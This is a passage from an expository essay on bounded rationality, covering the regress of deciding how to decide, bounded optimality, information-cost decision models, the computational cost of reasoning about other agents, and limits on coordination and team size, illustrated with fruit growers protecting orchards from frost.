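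Lipman replies by following the series to its end. The agent starts with a list of actions and is unsure which is best, so we add every procedure for finding out, such as using a calculator. The agent is also unsure how well these procedures work, so we add ways of investigating them, such as buying a book of algorithms. Even after all the finite stages, the list is generally incomplete. For example, no finite stage includes a procedure that uses one calculation from the first stage, then one from the second, and so on forever. Lipman therefore continues beyond the finite stages, starting each new round from everything listed so far, and proves that some round eventually adds nothing new, assuming a limit on how much a single calculation can reveal. The final list contains every action and every way of thinking about the list itself. The agent takes whichever option looks best to it, though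 it may be wrong.

Lipman says explicitly that the modeller goes through this sequence, not the agent. Economists can use the theorem to answer the charge that they are inconsistent when they assume an optimal procedure, but it doesn't help anyone make a decision. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that the problems in such a sequence become less and less like those a bounded agent faces.

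Conlisk recommends stopping at F(P). It makes sense to ask what the best decision is and how much effort to spend approximating it, but Conlisk finds it "overly convoluted" to ask how much effort to spend on choosing the effort. The example of the covers supports this. A grower who guesses one hour of calculation instead of two loses only an extra 4, and one who guesses three loses only an extra 1, while one who does no calculation loses an extra 18. An agent could safely guess at the second or third level if the stakes always shrank like this from one level to the next, but they need not, and Conlisk admits that assuming the best choice of effort may be no more than "a compromise of expedience". Agents might learn the right effort from experience, but only over a long run of problems that call for the same effort. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) points out that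 people do stop at some finite level every day, and asks what makes it rational to stop there.

An agent can also avoid the regress by ignoring the effort that deliberation takes. In Ortega and colleagues' account, the agent searches for the best option, keeps its best answer so far, and acts on that answer when something interrupts the search. It doesn't need to know when the interruption will come. A grower could work this way by always having a current decision about the trees and improving it until the temperature drops. But if nothing interrupts, the grower may go on calculating long after it has stopped being worthwhile.

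### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian argue that an agent can't fully meet Good's standard, which requires the best possible sequence of calculations for each decision, because finding that sequence may take longer than the decision itself. They instead give the problem to the agent's designer, who looks for the best program rather than the best action or calculation.

Let M be a machine and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. Every program l that can run on M has a value V(l, M, **E**), the expected utility of what happens when M runs it. A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest value among the programs that M can run. V needs no separate term for computation time, because a program that runs for too long gets worse results, as when a chess program finds perfect moves but loses on time.

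Some program always meets this standard, since one of the programs that the machine can run must be at least as good as the rest. But it can be hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold more than 10²⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, and Russell and Subramanian do not know which.

Some simpler cases have known solutions. In one, a machine must act at a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. It can run three rules, which take two, five and seven seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. At the deadline, it follows the best rule that has finished. If it runs only the best rule, it finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected reward is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it runs the two faster rules in order, it has the first answer after two seconds and the better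 one after seven, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No program does better, though running the middle rule alone does equally well.

Running several rules had a clearer advantage in a simulation of a machine that reads postcodes. The machine had to sort each letter before the next one came, and it could choose among 40 neural networks, the slower of which were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network with the same computing power.

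The designer also has limited time, so the regress can start again at the design stage. But the designer does the work once, for a program that the agent may use thousands of times. The rule "cover the trees when the alarm sounds" saves the grower 6.4 a night. If finding it took effort worth 64, the savings match that effort after ten nights. This argument gives little support for designing a program that will make only one decision or whose environment will soon change.

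Russell and Subramanian also relax the standard so that a program counts as good if it can match any rival when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor. This helps designers when the deadline is unknown. They can build the best program for a deadline of one second, then for two, four, eight and so on, and have the machine run them in turn. For any true deadline t, one of these programs was built for a deadline of at least t and less than 2t. That program and all the earlier ones together take less than 4t, so a machine four times as fast always has a good enough answer ready by the deadline.

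Bounded optimality is advice for designers, including people who make rules for themselves in advance. It is of little use to an agent in the middle of a decision, because the agent can only run the program it has. Russell still preferred bounded optimality to the alternatives in an update of a 1997 paper.

### A price on leaving the default

The fourth standard is less specific about the machine. The agent has a default policy q, which gives the probability that it would choose each action without thinking. Deliberation replaces this with a new policy p, and the agent pays for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Ortega and colleagues call the quantity to maximise the free energy, a term from physics:

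F(p) = Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) D(p‖q)

Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a, and 1/β is the penalty per unit of divergence, so the penalty for thinking is small when β is large.

To find the best policy, let Z be the sum of q(a)exp(βU(a)) over all actions, and let p\*(a) = q(a)exp(βU(a))/Z. Taking logarithms gives U(a) = (1/β) ln[p\*(a)/q(a)] + (1/β) ln Z. Substituting this into the formula for F(p), we get

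F(p) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) D(p‖p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence in the second is smallest when p = p\*. The best policy is therefore p\*, which we can write as

p(a) ∝ q(a)exp(βU(a))

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a grower covers the trees on one night in five out of habit. The alarm has now sounded, which makes covering them better by 20 than leaving them uncovered. If we count utility in units of 20, covering has a utility of 1 and not covering has a utility of 0. At β = 1, the probability of covering is 0.2e/(0.2e + 0.8), or about 0.40.

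| β | Probability of covering | Probability of leaving uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 0 the penalty is infinite and the grower follows habit. When β is very large, the grower acts like the ideal agent.

At β = 1, the grower leaves the trees uncovered more often than not, even though covering them is better. This policy makes more sense as a description of an agent that has not finished working out both utilities, since an agent that had would take the higher one. Ortega and colleagues give a procedure that produces exactly these probabilities. The agent draws an action at random from its default policy and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U\*)), where U\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 1, the grower always accepts covering the trees and accepts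 leaving them uncovered with probability 0.37, so it needs about two draws on average to choose an action. This is a form of satisficing with a random threshold. The agent never has to compare all the options, and the number of draws depends on how likely the default policy is to produce good ones, not on how many options there are. But the agent must know U\* before it has found the best option.

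Ortega and colleagues use a model of random search to derive how much effort a decision takes. They assume that the effort of a search depends only on the probability of hitting the target in one draw, falls as this probability rises, and adds up when the agent narrows its options in stages. Only a logarithm has these properties, so reducing the options to an eighth takes three times as much effort as halving them. Ortega and Braun (2012) reach the same trade-off in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* by treating decision makers as physical machines that change state when they compute.

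The logarithmic cost function also understates how quickly effort grows when each draw takes work. Hitting a target with a probability of 1/8 takes eight draws on average, and one with a probability of 1/64 takes 64, but the logarithmic cost only doubles. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, treat this function as one of a large family of cost functions and note that the true cost depends on the process. Finding a name in a list of a million takes about 500,000 steps on average if the agent reads from the top, but only about 20 if the list is sorted and each step rules out half of the remaining names.

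The default can change with experience. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors*, Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2018) trained a neural network on an agent's past decisions so that each new search would start from a better guess. They also extended the approach to several defaults that specialise in different situations. The default with the smallest average divergence is the agent's own average behaviour across all situations. That divergence is then the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how much the agent's actions depend on its situation. Economists penalise this quantity in models of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced to explain why people respond slowly to information that anyone can get. Fully probabilistic design uses the same divergence but measures it from an ideal distribution over behaviour.

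With the original frost numbers, a grower who pays 10 per unit of mutual information should cover the trees on 71 per cent of the nights when the alarm sounds and 3 per cent of the silent ones. If the price is above about 23, the grower should ignore the alarm and never cover the trees. By the ideal agent's standard, that grower loses 6.4 a night, but paying attention to the alarm might cost more.

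A grower doesn't need to calculate any of this to behave this way. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) explains that, to an outside observer, interrupted planning looks as if it maximises the free energy. The agent therefore only has to follow the sampling procedure, and the formula describes its behaviour from outside.

### Good procedures and bad choices

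A sensible way of deciding can still lead to a bad choice. In Thorstad's example, someone wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This person rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a barely acceptable one for nearly $150. Most people would change their minds if someone pointed out what they had missed. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth.

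Simon and most later theorists avoid the paradox by judging the action by the procedure. If satisficing was a reasonable way to look for a room, then booking the room it led to was rational. Thorstad thinks this leaves out too much, and wants to judge the answer, the reasoning behind it and the decision to reason that way separately. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. There is evidence that they sense they might be wrong, so they don't seem to be failing to monitor their own thinking. Judging these things separately seems right for giving advice, because a traveller who regrets the room can still keep the method, which saves hours over many trips.

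Psychologists face the same question when they study human error. People depart from expected utility theory in many experiments, but an essay on Edge suggests that this may be because "we are comparing people to the wrong standard", and recommends bounded optimality instead. Resource-rational analysis is a method for comparing people to that standard. Researchers specify a problem people face and the mental resources available to them, work out which feasible strategy gives the best results after accounting for the resources it uses, and compare it with what people do. If the two don't match, they revise their assumptions about the problem or the resources and try again.

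The revisions worry critics because a researcher with enough freedom to choose the costs can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Conlisk made this complaint about ordinary utility maximisation: "Where the empirical arrow falls, there we paint the utility bullseye." If growers cover their trees on 71 per cent of alarm nights, a researcher can always say that attention must cost them 10. But that cost also implies that they cover the trees on 3 per cent of silent nights, which the researcher can check. If the crop doubles in value and the cost of attention stays the same, growers should cover the trees on almost every alarm night and on about 9 per cent of silent ones. Conlisk recommends this kind of discipline, in which departures from the ideal must vary systematically with the cost of deliberation.

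Even a successful prediction doesn't explain how people came to use the best strategy. The researcher may have needed a computer and several months to find it, and the regress objection rules out saying that people worked it out for themselves. Learning or evolution could have led them to it, as Conlisk suggests for the choice of effort, but only if they met similar problems often enough. The case for resource rationality is therefore stronger for tasks people repeat often, such as catching a ball, than for rare ones, such as choosing a pension.

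## Why reasoning about other agents multiplies the cost

A neighbour's behaviour, unlike frost, might depend on what a grower expects. Suppose two growers share a wind machine that protects both orchards and takes two people to run. A weather service texts both growers when frost is certain, but some messages fail to arrive. Going out costs a grower 30, and frost destroys 100 worth of fruit in each orchard unless both go out. A grower who gets the warning should go out if the probability that the other will go out is above 0.3, because the expected saving is then more than 30.

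The need to estimate that probability leads to a general argument about bounded agents:

1. To coordinate well, an agent has to predict what its partners will do.
2. What a partner does depends on its beliefs, including its beliefs about the agent.
3. The agent therefore needs beliefs about its partners' beliefs, about their beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on.
4. A bounded agent can't hold or compute all of these, and every extra partner adds more of them.

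If this is right, a bounded agent can coordinate well with only a limited number of partners. The claim about how much computation this reasoning takes has strong mathematical support. It is less clear that good coordination needs such detailed predictions.

### Beliefs about beliefs

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) calls the problem "an infinite regress in reciprocal expectations". In its example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. A firm's first-order expectation is a probability distribution over its rival's possible payoffs. Its second-order expectation is a distribution over the first-order expectations that the rival might have, and so on. With n players, each needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones. With ten players, each needs 9 first-order expectations, 81 second-order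 ones and 729 third-order ones.

The expectations also get larger with each order. Suppose a rival's costs are either high or low, and everyone rounds probabilities to the nearest tenth. There are 11 possible first-order expectations, since the probability that costs are high can be 0, 0.1, and so on up to 1. A second-order expectation assigns a probability to each of those 11, and there are 184,756 ways to do this. A third-order expectation assigns a probability to each of those 184,756.

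Harsanyi avoided the regress by giving each player a type, which covers everything about the player that matters, including its payoffs and its information. Each player knows its own type, and all of them know one joint distribution over everybody's types (a common prior). For the two growers, a type is just whether the warning arrived:

| | B gets the warning | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A gets the warning | 0.4 | 0.1 |
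| A does not | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If A gets the warning, the probability that B did too is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A can also work out what B believes. There is a 0.8 probability that B got the warning and assigns a probability of 0.8 to A having got it, and a 0.2 probability that B didn't get it and assigns a probability of 0.2 to A having got it. All higher-order beliefs follow from the same four numbers, so the growers never have to write those beliefs down.

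The table still has to be small enough to use, and ten players with ten types each have ten billion combinations of types. The growers' table also doesn't determine what they will do. Each might go out only if the warning arrives. A warned grower then expects to save 80 by going out and an unwarned one only 20, so neither has a reason to change. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Neither grower ever going out is also an equilibrium, because one person can't run the machine.

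Assuming that everyone plays an equilibrium stops the regress, but someone still has to find the equilibrium. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, even for two players with a full table of payoffs. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. Finding the equilibrium with the best payoffs is no easier. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard.

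Games between bounded agents may have no equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with equal probability. Some common learning programs can only settle on a fixed action. When two of them play each other, there is no equilibrium and they never settle, because every fixed action loses to some other action. Bowling and Veloso also identify kinds of limits under which an equilibrium still exists.

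### Planning for a team

Planning for several agents is much harder than planning for one if each sees something different. This is true even when the agents have the same aims, so they don't have to worry about each other's motives, and one planner can write instructions for all of them in advance. The standard model of this problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agents share a single reward that depends on what all of them do, and each acts only on its own observations.

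Suppose each agent has two actions and gets one of two observations between steps. A four-step plan then specifies an action for each of the 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible observation histories, so each agent has 2¹⁵ possible plans.

| Agents | Entries to fill in | Joint plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 2 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |
| 3 | 45 | about 35 trillion |

A fifth step would raise the number for two agents to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

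Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete even with only two agents (*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, 2013; journal version 2002). The single-agent problem is PSPACE-complete, so a fast general method is very unlikely for one agent but impossible for a team. In the worst case, exact methods take exponential time for one agent and probably take doubly exponential time for two, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

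If the two agents could share every observation immediately, they would act as a single agent with four joint actions and four joint observations. Their plan would have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 entries, giving 4⁸⁵, or about 10⁵¹, possible plans. That is far more than the billion or so without sharing, yet the problem would drop back into PSPACE, so the number of plans doesn't explain the difference in difficulty. A team that shares its observations can sum them up in one probability distribution over the state of the world, then work backwards from the last step to find the best joint action for each distribution. Without sharing, one agent's best action depends on what the other would do after everything it might have seen, and vice versa, so the planner has to fit all 30 entries together.

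The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a puzzle about covering a huge square grid with tiles, where only certain kinds of tile may lie next to each other. Two grid positions are chosen at random, and each agent sees only one of them and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, if they name incompatible tiles for neighbouring positions, or if the tile in the top left corner is of the wrong kind. Because they can't confer, they can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed on a complete and correct tiling beforehand. Forty coin flips are enough to pick two positions in a grid of more than a million squares, so a problem with a short description can require the agents to agree on more than a million tiles. A single agent that saw both positions would only need to name two tiles that fit together.

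Restricting how the agents interact can make planning easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is only NP-complete if no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe, and the agents' observations together reveal the full state. Each agent can then act on its own current situation and ignore its history. If these agents also share a single goal and every action has the same cost, a fast method can solve the problem. With a shared goal but without this independence, the problem stays NEXP-complete.

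### Learning what the others will do

Agents that meet repeatedly could try to learn each other's behaviour from experience. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever. Each is an ideal Bayesian agent with a prior over the others' strategies, where a strategy specifies what to do after every possible history of the game. If the players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use, they learn to predict play accurately, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. It is enough for each player's prior to give the true strategies some positive probability, however small, which game theorists call a grain of truth.

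For example, suppose a grower gives a probability of 0.001 to the neighbour always going out when warned, and 0.999 to the neighbour deciding by coin toss. Each time the neighbour goes out when warned, the odds of "always" double. After ten such times in a row, the probability of "always" is just over 0.5, and after twenty it is 0.999.

The neighbour's true strategy is also to learn about the grower and respond as well as possible, so the grower's prior has to include strategies as sophisticated as the grower's own. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always gains by defecting but both are better off if both cooperate. Suppose each believes that the other will cooperate until a certain round, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. The best response to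 any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the players have a grain of truth. If they also allow for tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that no rule can predict every opponent. Whatever the rule, an opponent can go left whenever it gives "left" a probability of 1/2 or less, and right otherwise, so the forecast is always off by at least 1/2. A player therefore has to ignore some of the opponent's possible strategies, and might consider only those below some level of complexity.

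Nachbar's argument against this is easiest to follow in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ. If the first player uses any simple strategy that doesn't involve chance, the second player could work out each move and show the opposite side. This counter-strategy is about as simple, so the first player must consider it possible. But a player who could learn to predict that opponent would not stick to a strategy that loses every round. The simple strategy is therefore not a best response, and the real best response is more complex than anything the other player considers. The argument extends to strategies that involve chance. It shows that learning can fail, though Nachbar doesn't claim that failure is certain or even likely.

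Foster and Young (2012), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion without restricting what the players believe or how they learn. Their players match pennies for small prizes, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. A rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails have the same expected utility. If tastes can vary continuously, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so both players pick a definite side. But they can't both be predicting correctly, because whoever was about to lose would switch. This version assumes short-sighted players, but the full theorem also covers patient ones. With probability one, someone never learns to predict, and according to the abstract of the published version (2001) the forecasts are well off "a positive fraction of the time". An outside observer may still see a pattern, because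 the overall shares of heads and tails can settle near the equilibrium while the players go on mispredicting each other.

Leike and colleagues found a way around these results. Their set includes every strategy a computer could carry out, along with the best responses to beliefs about that set. To build it, they let the players use an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which determines whether a program's chance of producing some output is above a given number, even if the program uses the oracle too. A program could use the oracle to predict which of two actions it is more likely to take and then do the other. The oracle's answer in this case is random, which avoids the contradiction, and the program takes each action half the time.

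*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian players, which was not fully correct in the 2016 paper. It also explains why the impossibility results don't apply. Nachbar's result assumes that for every strategy involving chance, the players also consider a related one without it, but the set of strategies used here does not satisfy that assumption. Foster and Young's result requires payoffs that vary continuously, whereas here the payoffs have to be computable and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

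So the obstacle to mutual prediction isn't purely logical, at least for agents with an oracle. But no computer can work out the oracle's answers exactly. A program can produce better and better approximations, but it can never compute how close they are, so the oracle result gives bounded agents no usable method for predicting each other.

### Stopping after a few steps

An agent can also stop the regress early. In the level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without reasoning about the other players, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

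The economist Rosemarie Nagel tested this in 1995 with a guessing game. Each player picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Players who reasoned without limit would all pick 0, the equilibrium. The average first guess was about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22. The best guess was therefore about 24, much closer to the level-2 guess than to the equilibrium.

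In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player thinks the others are spread over all the levels below their own. An average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted many games. With that average, 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1 and 25 per cent at level 2. A level-2 player thinks the others are 40 per cent level 0 and 60 per cent level 1, expects an average guess of 40, and picks about 27. The average guess across all levels is about 33.5, a little below what Nagel observed.

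These numbers don't measure how far people can reason, because someone who could go through a hundred steps should still guess 24 if everyone else averages 37. The predictions also depend on what level 0 does, which is easy to guess when people pick numbers but much harder in an unfamiliar situation. Still, the results count against the idea that an agent needs the whole hierarchy of beliefs. When the others stop early, the higher orders no longer affect what they do. Game theorists have been slow to allow for this. The standard framework treats players as if their depth of reasoning were infinite, as Kets (2014) points out in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*. Kets generalises Harsanyi's types to players who stop at some finite depth.

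Even a few steps can take a lot of computation when each one involves planning ahead. In 2005 Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent plans by modeling another agent as a planner that models the first agent in turn, down to some fixed depth. If each agent considers ten possible models of the other at every level, planning three levels deep requires solving about 10³ = 1,000 single-agent planning problems. If each agent has to model four others, the number rises to about 40³ = 64,000.

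Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, reduced the computation needed by assuming that every agent can compute only a limited amount. They simulated six or eight drones that had to swap places across a shared space without colliding. Each drone started from a default policy and was penalized for deliberation, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that policy, as in the free-energy model. The drones repeatedly updated their plans in response to one another's and usually converged within ten rounds. A drone with a smaller penalty than the rest flew almost straight while the others moved aside, and a drone with a larger penalty took a detour above them. Better reasoning therefore shortened a drone's route, but every drone knew in advance how much the others could compute, which real partners rarely know.

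### Coordinating without models

People often coordinate while knowing almost nothing about each other. A driver who only wants to match the others does best to keep right whenever more than half of them do, and can learn whether they do by watching the road, without working out what the others believe. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), says that other agents' acts are, like the weather, "just facts about an uncertain world".

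Agents can coordinate even without experience to learn from. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked 42 people to name heads or tails, trying to match a partner they couldn't talk to. Thirty-six of them said heads. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had tossed coins. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. The growers could use one too. "Go out when the warning comes" is an obvious rule, and by following it they would reach the better of their two equilibria without discussion.

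People can follow a convention without reasoning through endless levels of what others know. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For Lewis, a convention involves common knowledge that people follow it. But a public event can give everyone reason to believe each of these things without anyone going through the list. Drivers can rely on the rule of the road even if they have never thought about what other drivers think they think.

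So the argument's opening premise is too strong. To coordinate, agents need to predict what others will do only accurately enough for the choice at hand, and a convention can let them do this without modeling the others' beliefs. The growers need to know only whether a probability is above 0.3.

Detailed prediction can even do harm. In the simulations of *Collective motion of predictive swarms*, agents compete for a resource. Some move towards where there is more of it, while others act on forecasts. A few forecasters among many simple agents do better than the rest, and looking further ahead helps them, but when most agents forecast, those that look further ahead get less because agents change each other's behaviour by acting on their forecasts.

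Conventions can be hard to find. In the tiling puzzle, the agreed tiling is a convention. Once the agents have it, each just looks up the tile for its own position, so the only difficulty is finding a tiling that works. Communities often find conventions by trial and error, but the result may be poor, such as the growers' equilibrium in which both always stay in bed. A new problem may have no convention at all. The agents also need to want the same outcome, or nearly so. In matching pennies, a player can exploit any regularity in the opponent's play, so the players can't avoid having to predict each other by agreeing on a rule.

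## How many partners a bounded agent can coordinate with

A convention spares agents the effort of predicting one another. Without one, an agent has to spend something on each partner, whether it watches the partner, remembers their past dealings or works out its next move. This leads to a simple argument for a limit:

1. The agent has a fixed budget of computation or time for dealing with its partners before it must act.
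2. Each partner uses up at least some minimum amount of that budget.
3. Nothing free can replace this spending.
4. The agent therefore can't have more partners than the budget divided by the minimum.

With a budget of 1,000,000 steps and a minimum of 1,000 steps per partner, an agent can coordinate with at most 1,000 partners. The limit is much lower if the partners' actions interact. An agent that has to check every pair of partners for clashes, at 1,000 steps per pair, can coordinate with only 45, because 45 partners form 990 pairs and 46 form 1,035. Some tasks require a joint model, with an entry for every combination of what the partners might do. With ten possible actions per partner and one step per entry, six partners use up the whole budget.

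| Steps needed for k partners | Limit with 1,000,000 steps | Limit with 1,000,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for each partner | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 for each pair | 45 | 1,414 |
| 10ᵏ for a joint model | 6 | 9 |

A computer a thousand times as fast adds only three partners to the joint model. Simplifying the problem can add far more. Suppose a grower needs at least five neighbours to turn up for a job, doesn't care which five, and thinks that each decides independently. The grower can go through the neighbours one by one, updating a short table that gives the probability of each possible turnout. This takes about k²/2 updates for k neighbours, so a million updates are enough for about 1,400 neighbours. The shortcut fails if the neighbours' decisions depend on one another in complicated ways.

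For some tasks, an agent can ignore most of the group. A newcomer who watches about 400 drivers can estimate the share who keep right to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, in a town of 10,000 or a country of 100 million. The newcomer's budget still limits how many drivers they can watch, but it does not limit the size of the group that can coordinate.

The most questionable premise is that nothing can replace the resources an agent spends on partners without requiring resources itself. Conventions, prices, managers or a simple count of votes can replace that spending, although someone may have to provide resources for them.

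### The best size for a team

Even a partner that an agent can afford may not be worth the cost. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, model a team that splits a job's tasks equally among its n members. In a larger team, each member has fewer tasks and becomes better at them. But the cost of coordination per member, C(n), also rises with n. Each member's net output is

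y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where B is the output per member before coordination costs and H is the general knowledge available to the team. The best size is where one more member would add as much to C as to B.

Suppose that B is 40√n and C is 5n for each member. The total of C across the team is then 5n², which grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs.

| Team size | Output per member | Coordination cost per member | Net output per member |
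|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 16 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 36 | 240 | 180 | 60 |
| 64 | 320 | 320 | 0 |

The best team has 16 members, although larger teams produce more per member before costs are subtracted. If better knowledge doubles output, the best size rises to 64. If the coordination cost doubles instead, the best size falls to 4.

Becker and Murphy use the model to explain why most paediatricians don't specialise in a single disease. If they did, parents would have to take their child to several specialists, because they often don't know what is wrong. Growing knowledge favours more specialisation. Probably no more than 15 per cent of doctors in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75 per cent of American doctors in the late twentieth.

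Becker and Murphy's coordination costs include incentive problems as well as computation. Someone who gets a smaller share of the output has more reason to shirk, and in a team where every task is essential, any member can hold up the rest to demand a better deal. A team in their sense can span many firms. Even pencil makers rely on many suppliers, most of whom never meet. Becker and Murphy credit the economist Friedrich Hayek with seeing that prices make this possible, because they let people use knowledge that no single person has. A pencil maker who sees the price of graphite rise can use less of it without knowing anything about the mine.

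As in resource-rational analysis, a model can fit any single result with some choice of costs, so the useful test is whether it predicts how teams change as knowledge or costs change. For example, Becker and Murphy expected workers in centrally planned economies to be less specialised, but they knew of no systematic evidence on this.

### Counting a manager's relationships

In a chapter of *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937), the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to calculate how many people one manager can supervise. He argued that managers underestimate the burden because they count only their relationship with each subordinate. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has six relationships to consider instead of two, because he also has to consider how each behaves when the other is present and what each thinks of the other.

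With n subordinates, there are n direct relationships, n(n − 1) cross relationships between subordinates, and n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) group relationships, which count each possible group once for every member. The total is

n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

or 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 24,708 for twelve. Graicunas concluded that managers should have at most five subordinates, and preferably four, unless the work is routine.

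The formula alone doesn't imply this limit. Graicunas had to assume that a manager can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers the formula gives for four subordinates. The formula also counts every group that could form. Twelve subordinates can form 4,083 groups of two or more, and most of these will never meet.

The limit has an exception for routine work. If subordinates' tasks don't affect one another, most of the cross and group relationships don't matter, and the manager's workload grows only with the number of people. Graicunas gave the example of a British general in the First World War who had six direct subordinates, three of whom commanded similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

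### Hierarchies

A limit on how many people each manager can supervise doesn't limit the size of the organisation. If every manager supervises five people, a hierarchy with five levels of managers has 781 managers and 3,125 workers, and each further level multiplies the number of workers by five. But this works only if managers can summarise what they learn for the level above.

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as information processors of limited capacity, and judges an organisation by how many managers it needs and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out a decision. Suppose a fruit company needs the total of the losses forecast for tonight at 1,024 orchards, and a manager can add one figure a minute. A single manager would take over 17 hours. With 32 managers, each adds up 32 figures in 32 minutes. Half of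 them then pass their totals to the other half, who add them to their own. After five such rounds, each taking a minute, one manager has the grand total, 37 minutes after the start. With 512 managers the calculation takes 11 minutes, so the extra 480 managers save only 26 minutes.

An organisation may also need more managers to keep up with its work. If 1,024 new figures arrive every hour, a single manager falls further behind, even if the company can tolerate delays. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* identifies this second benefit in both Radner's work and a 1994 model by Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont. In the 1994 model, managers also process a type of information faster with practice, and the firm must weigh this gain from specialisation against the time they spend communicating.

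Adding up losses suits a hierarchy because a subtotal contains everything the next manager needs. Many problems have no such short summary. A manager who has to stop two departments from booking the same lorry needs to see their timetables, and their total mileages would not help.

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, gives a different reason for hierarchies. It would be wasteful for everyone to learn how to solve rare problems, and finding the person who can solve a particular one takes effort. Production workers therefore learn to solve the common or easy problems, and specialists handle the rest. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 90 per cent of them, and a specialist spends a twentieth of a day on each problem the workers can't solve. One specialist can then support 200 workers, but only 40 if the workers can solve just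 half of their problems. The number of workers a specialist can support therefore depends on what the workers know, which Graicunas's count leaves out.

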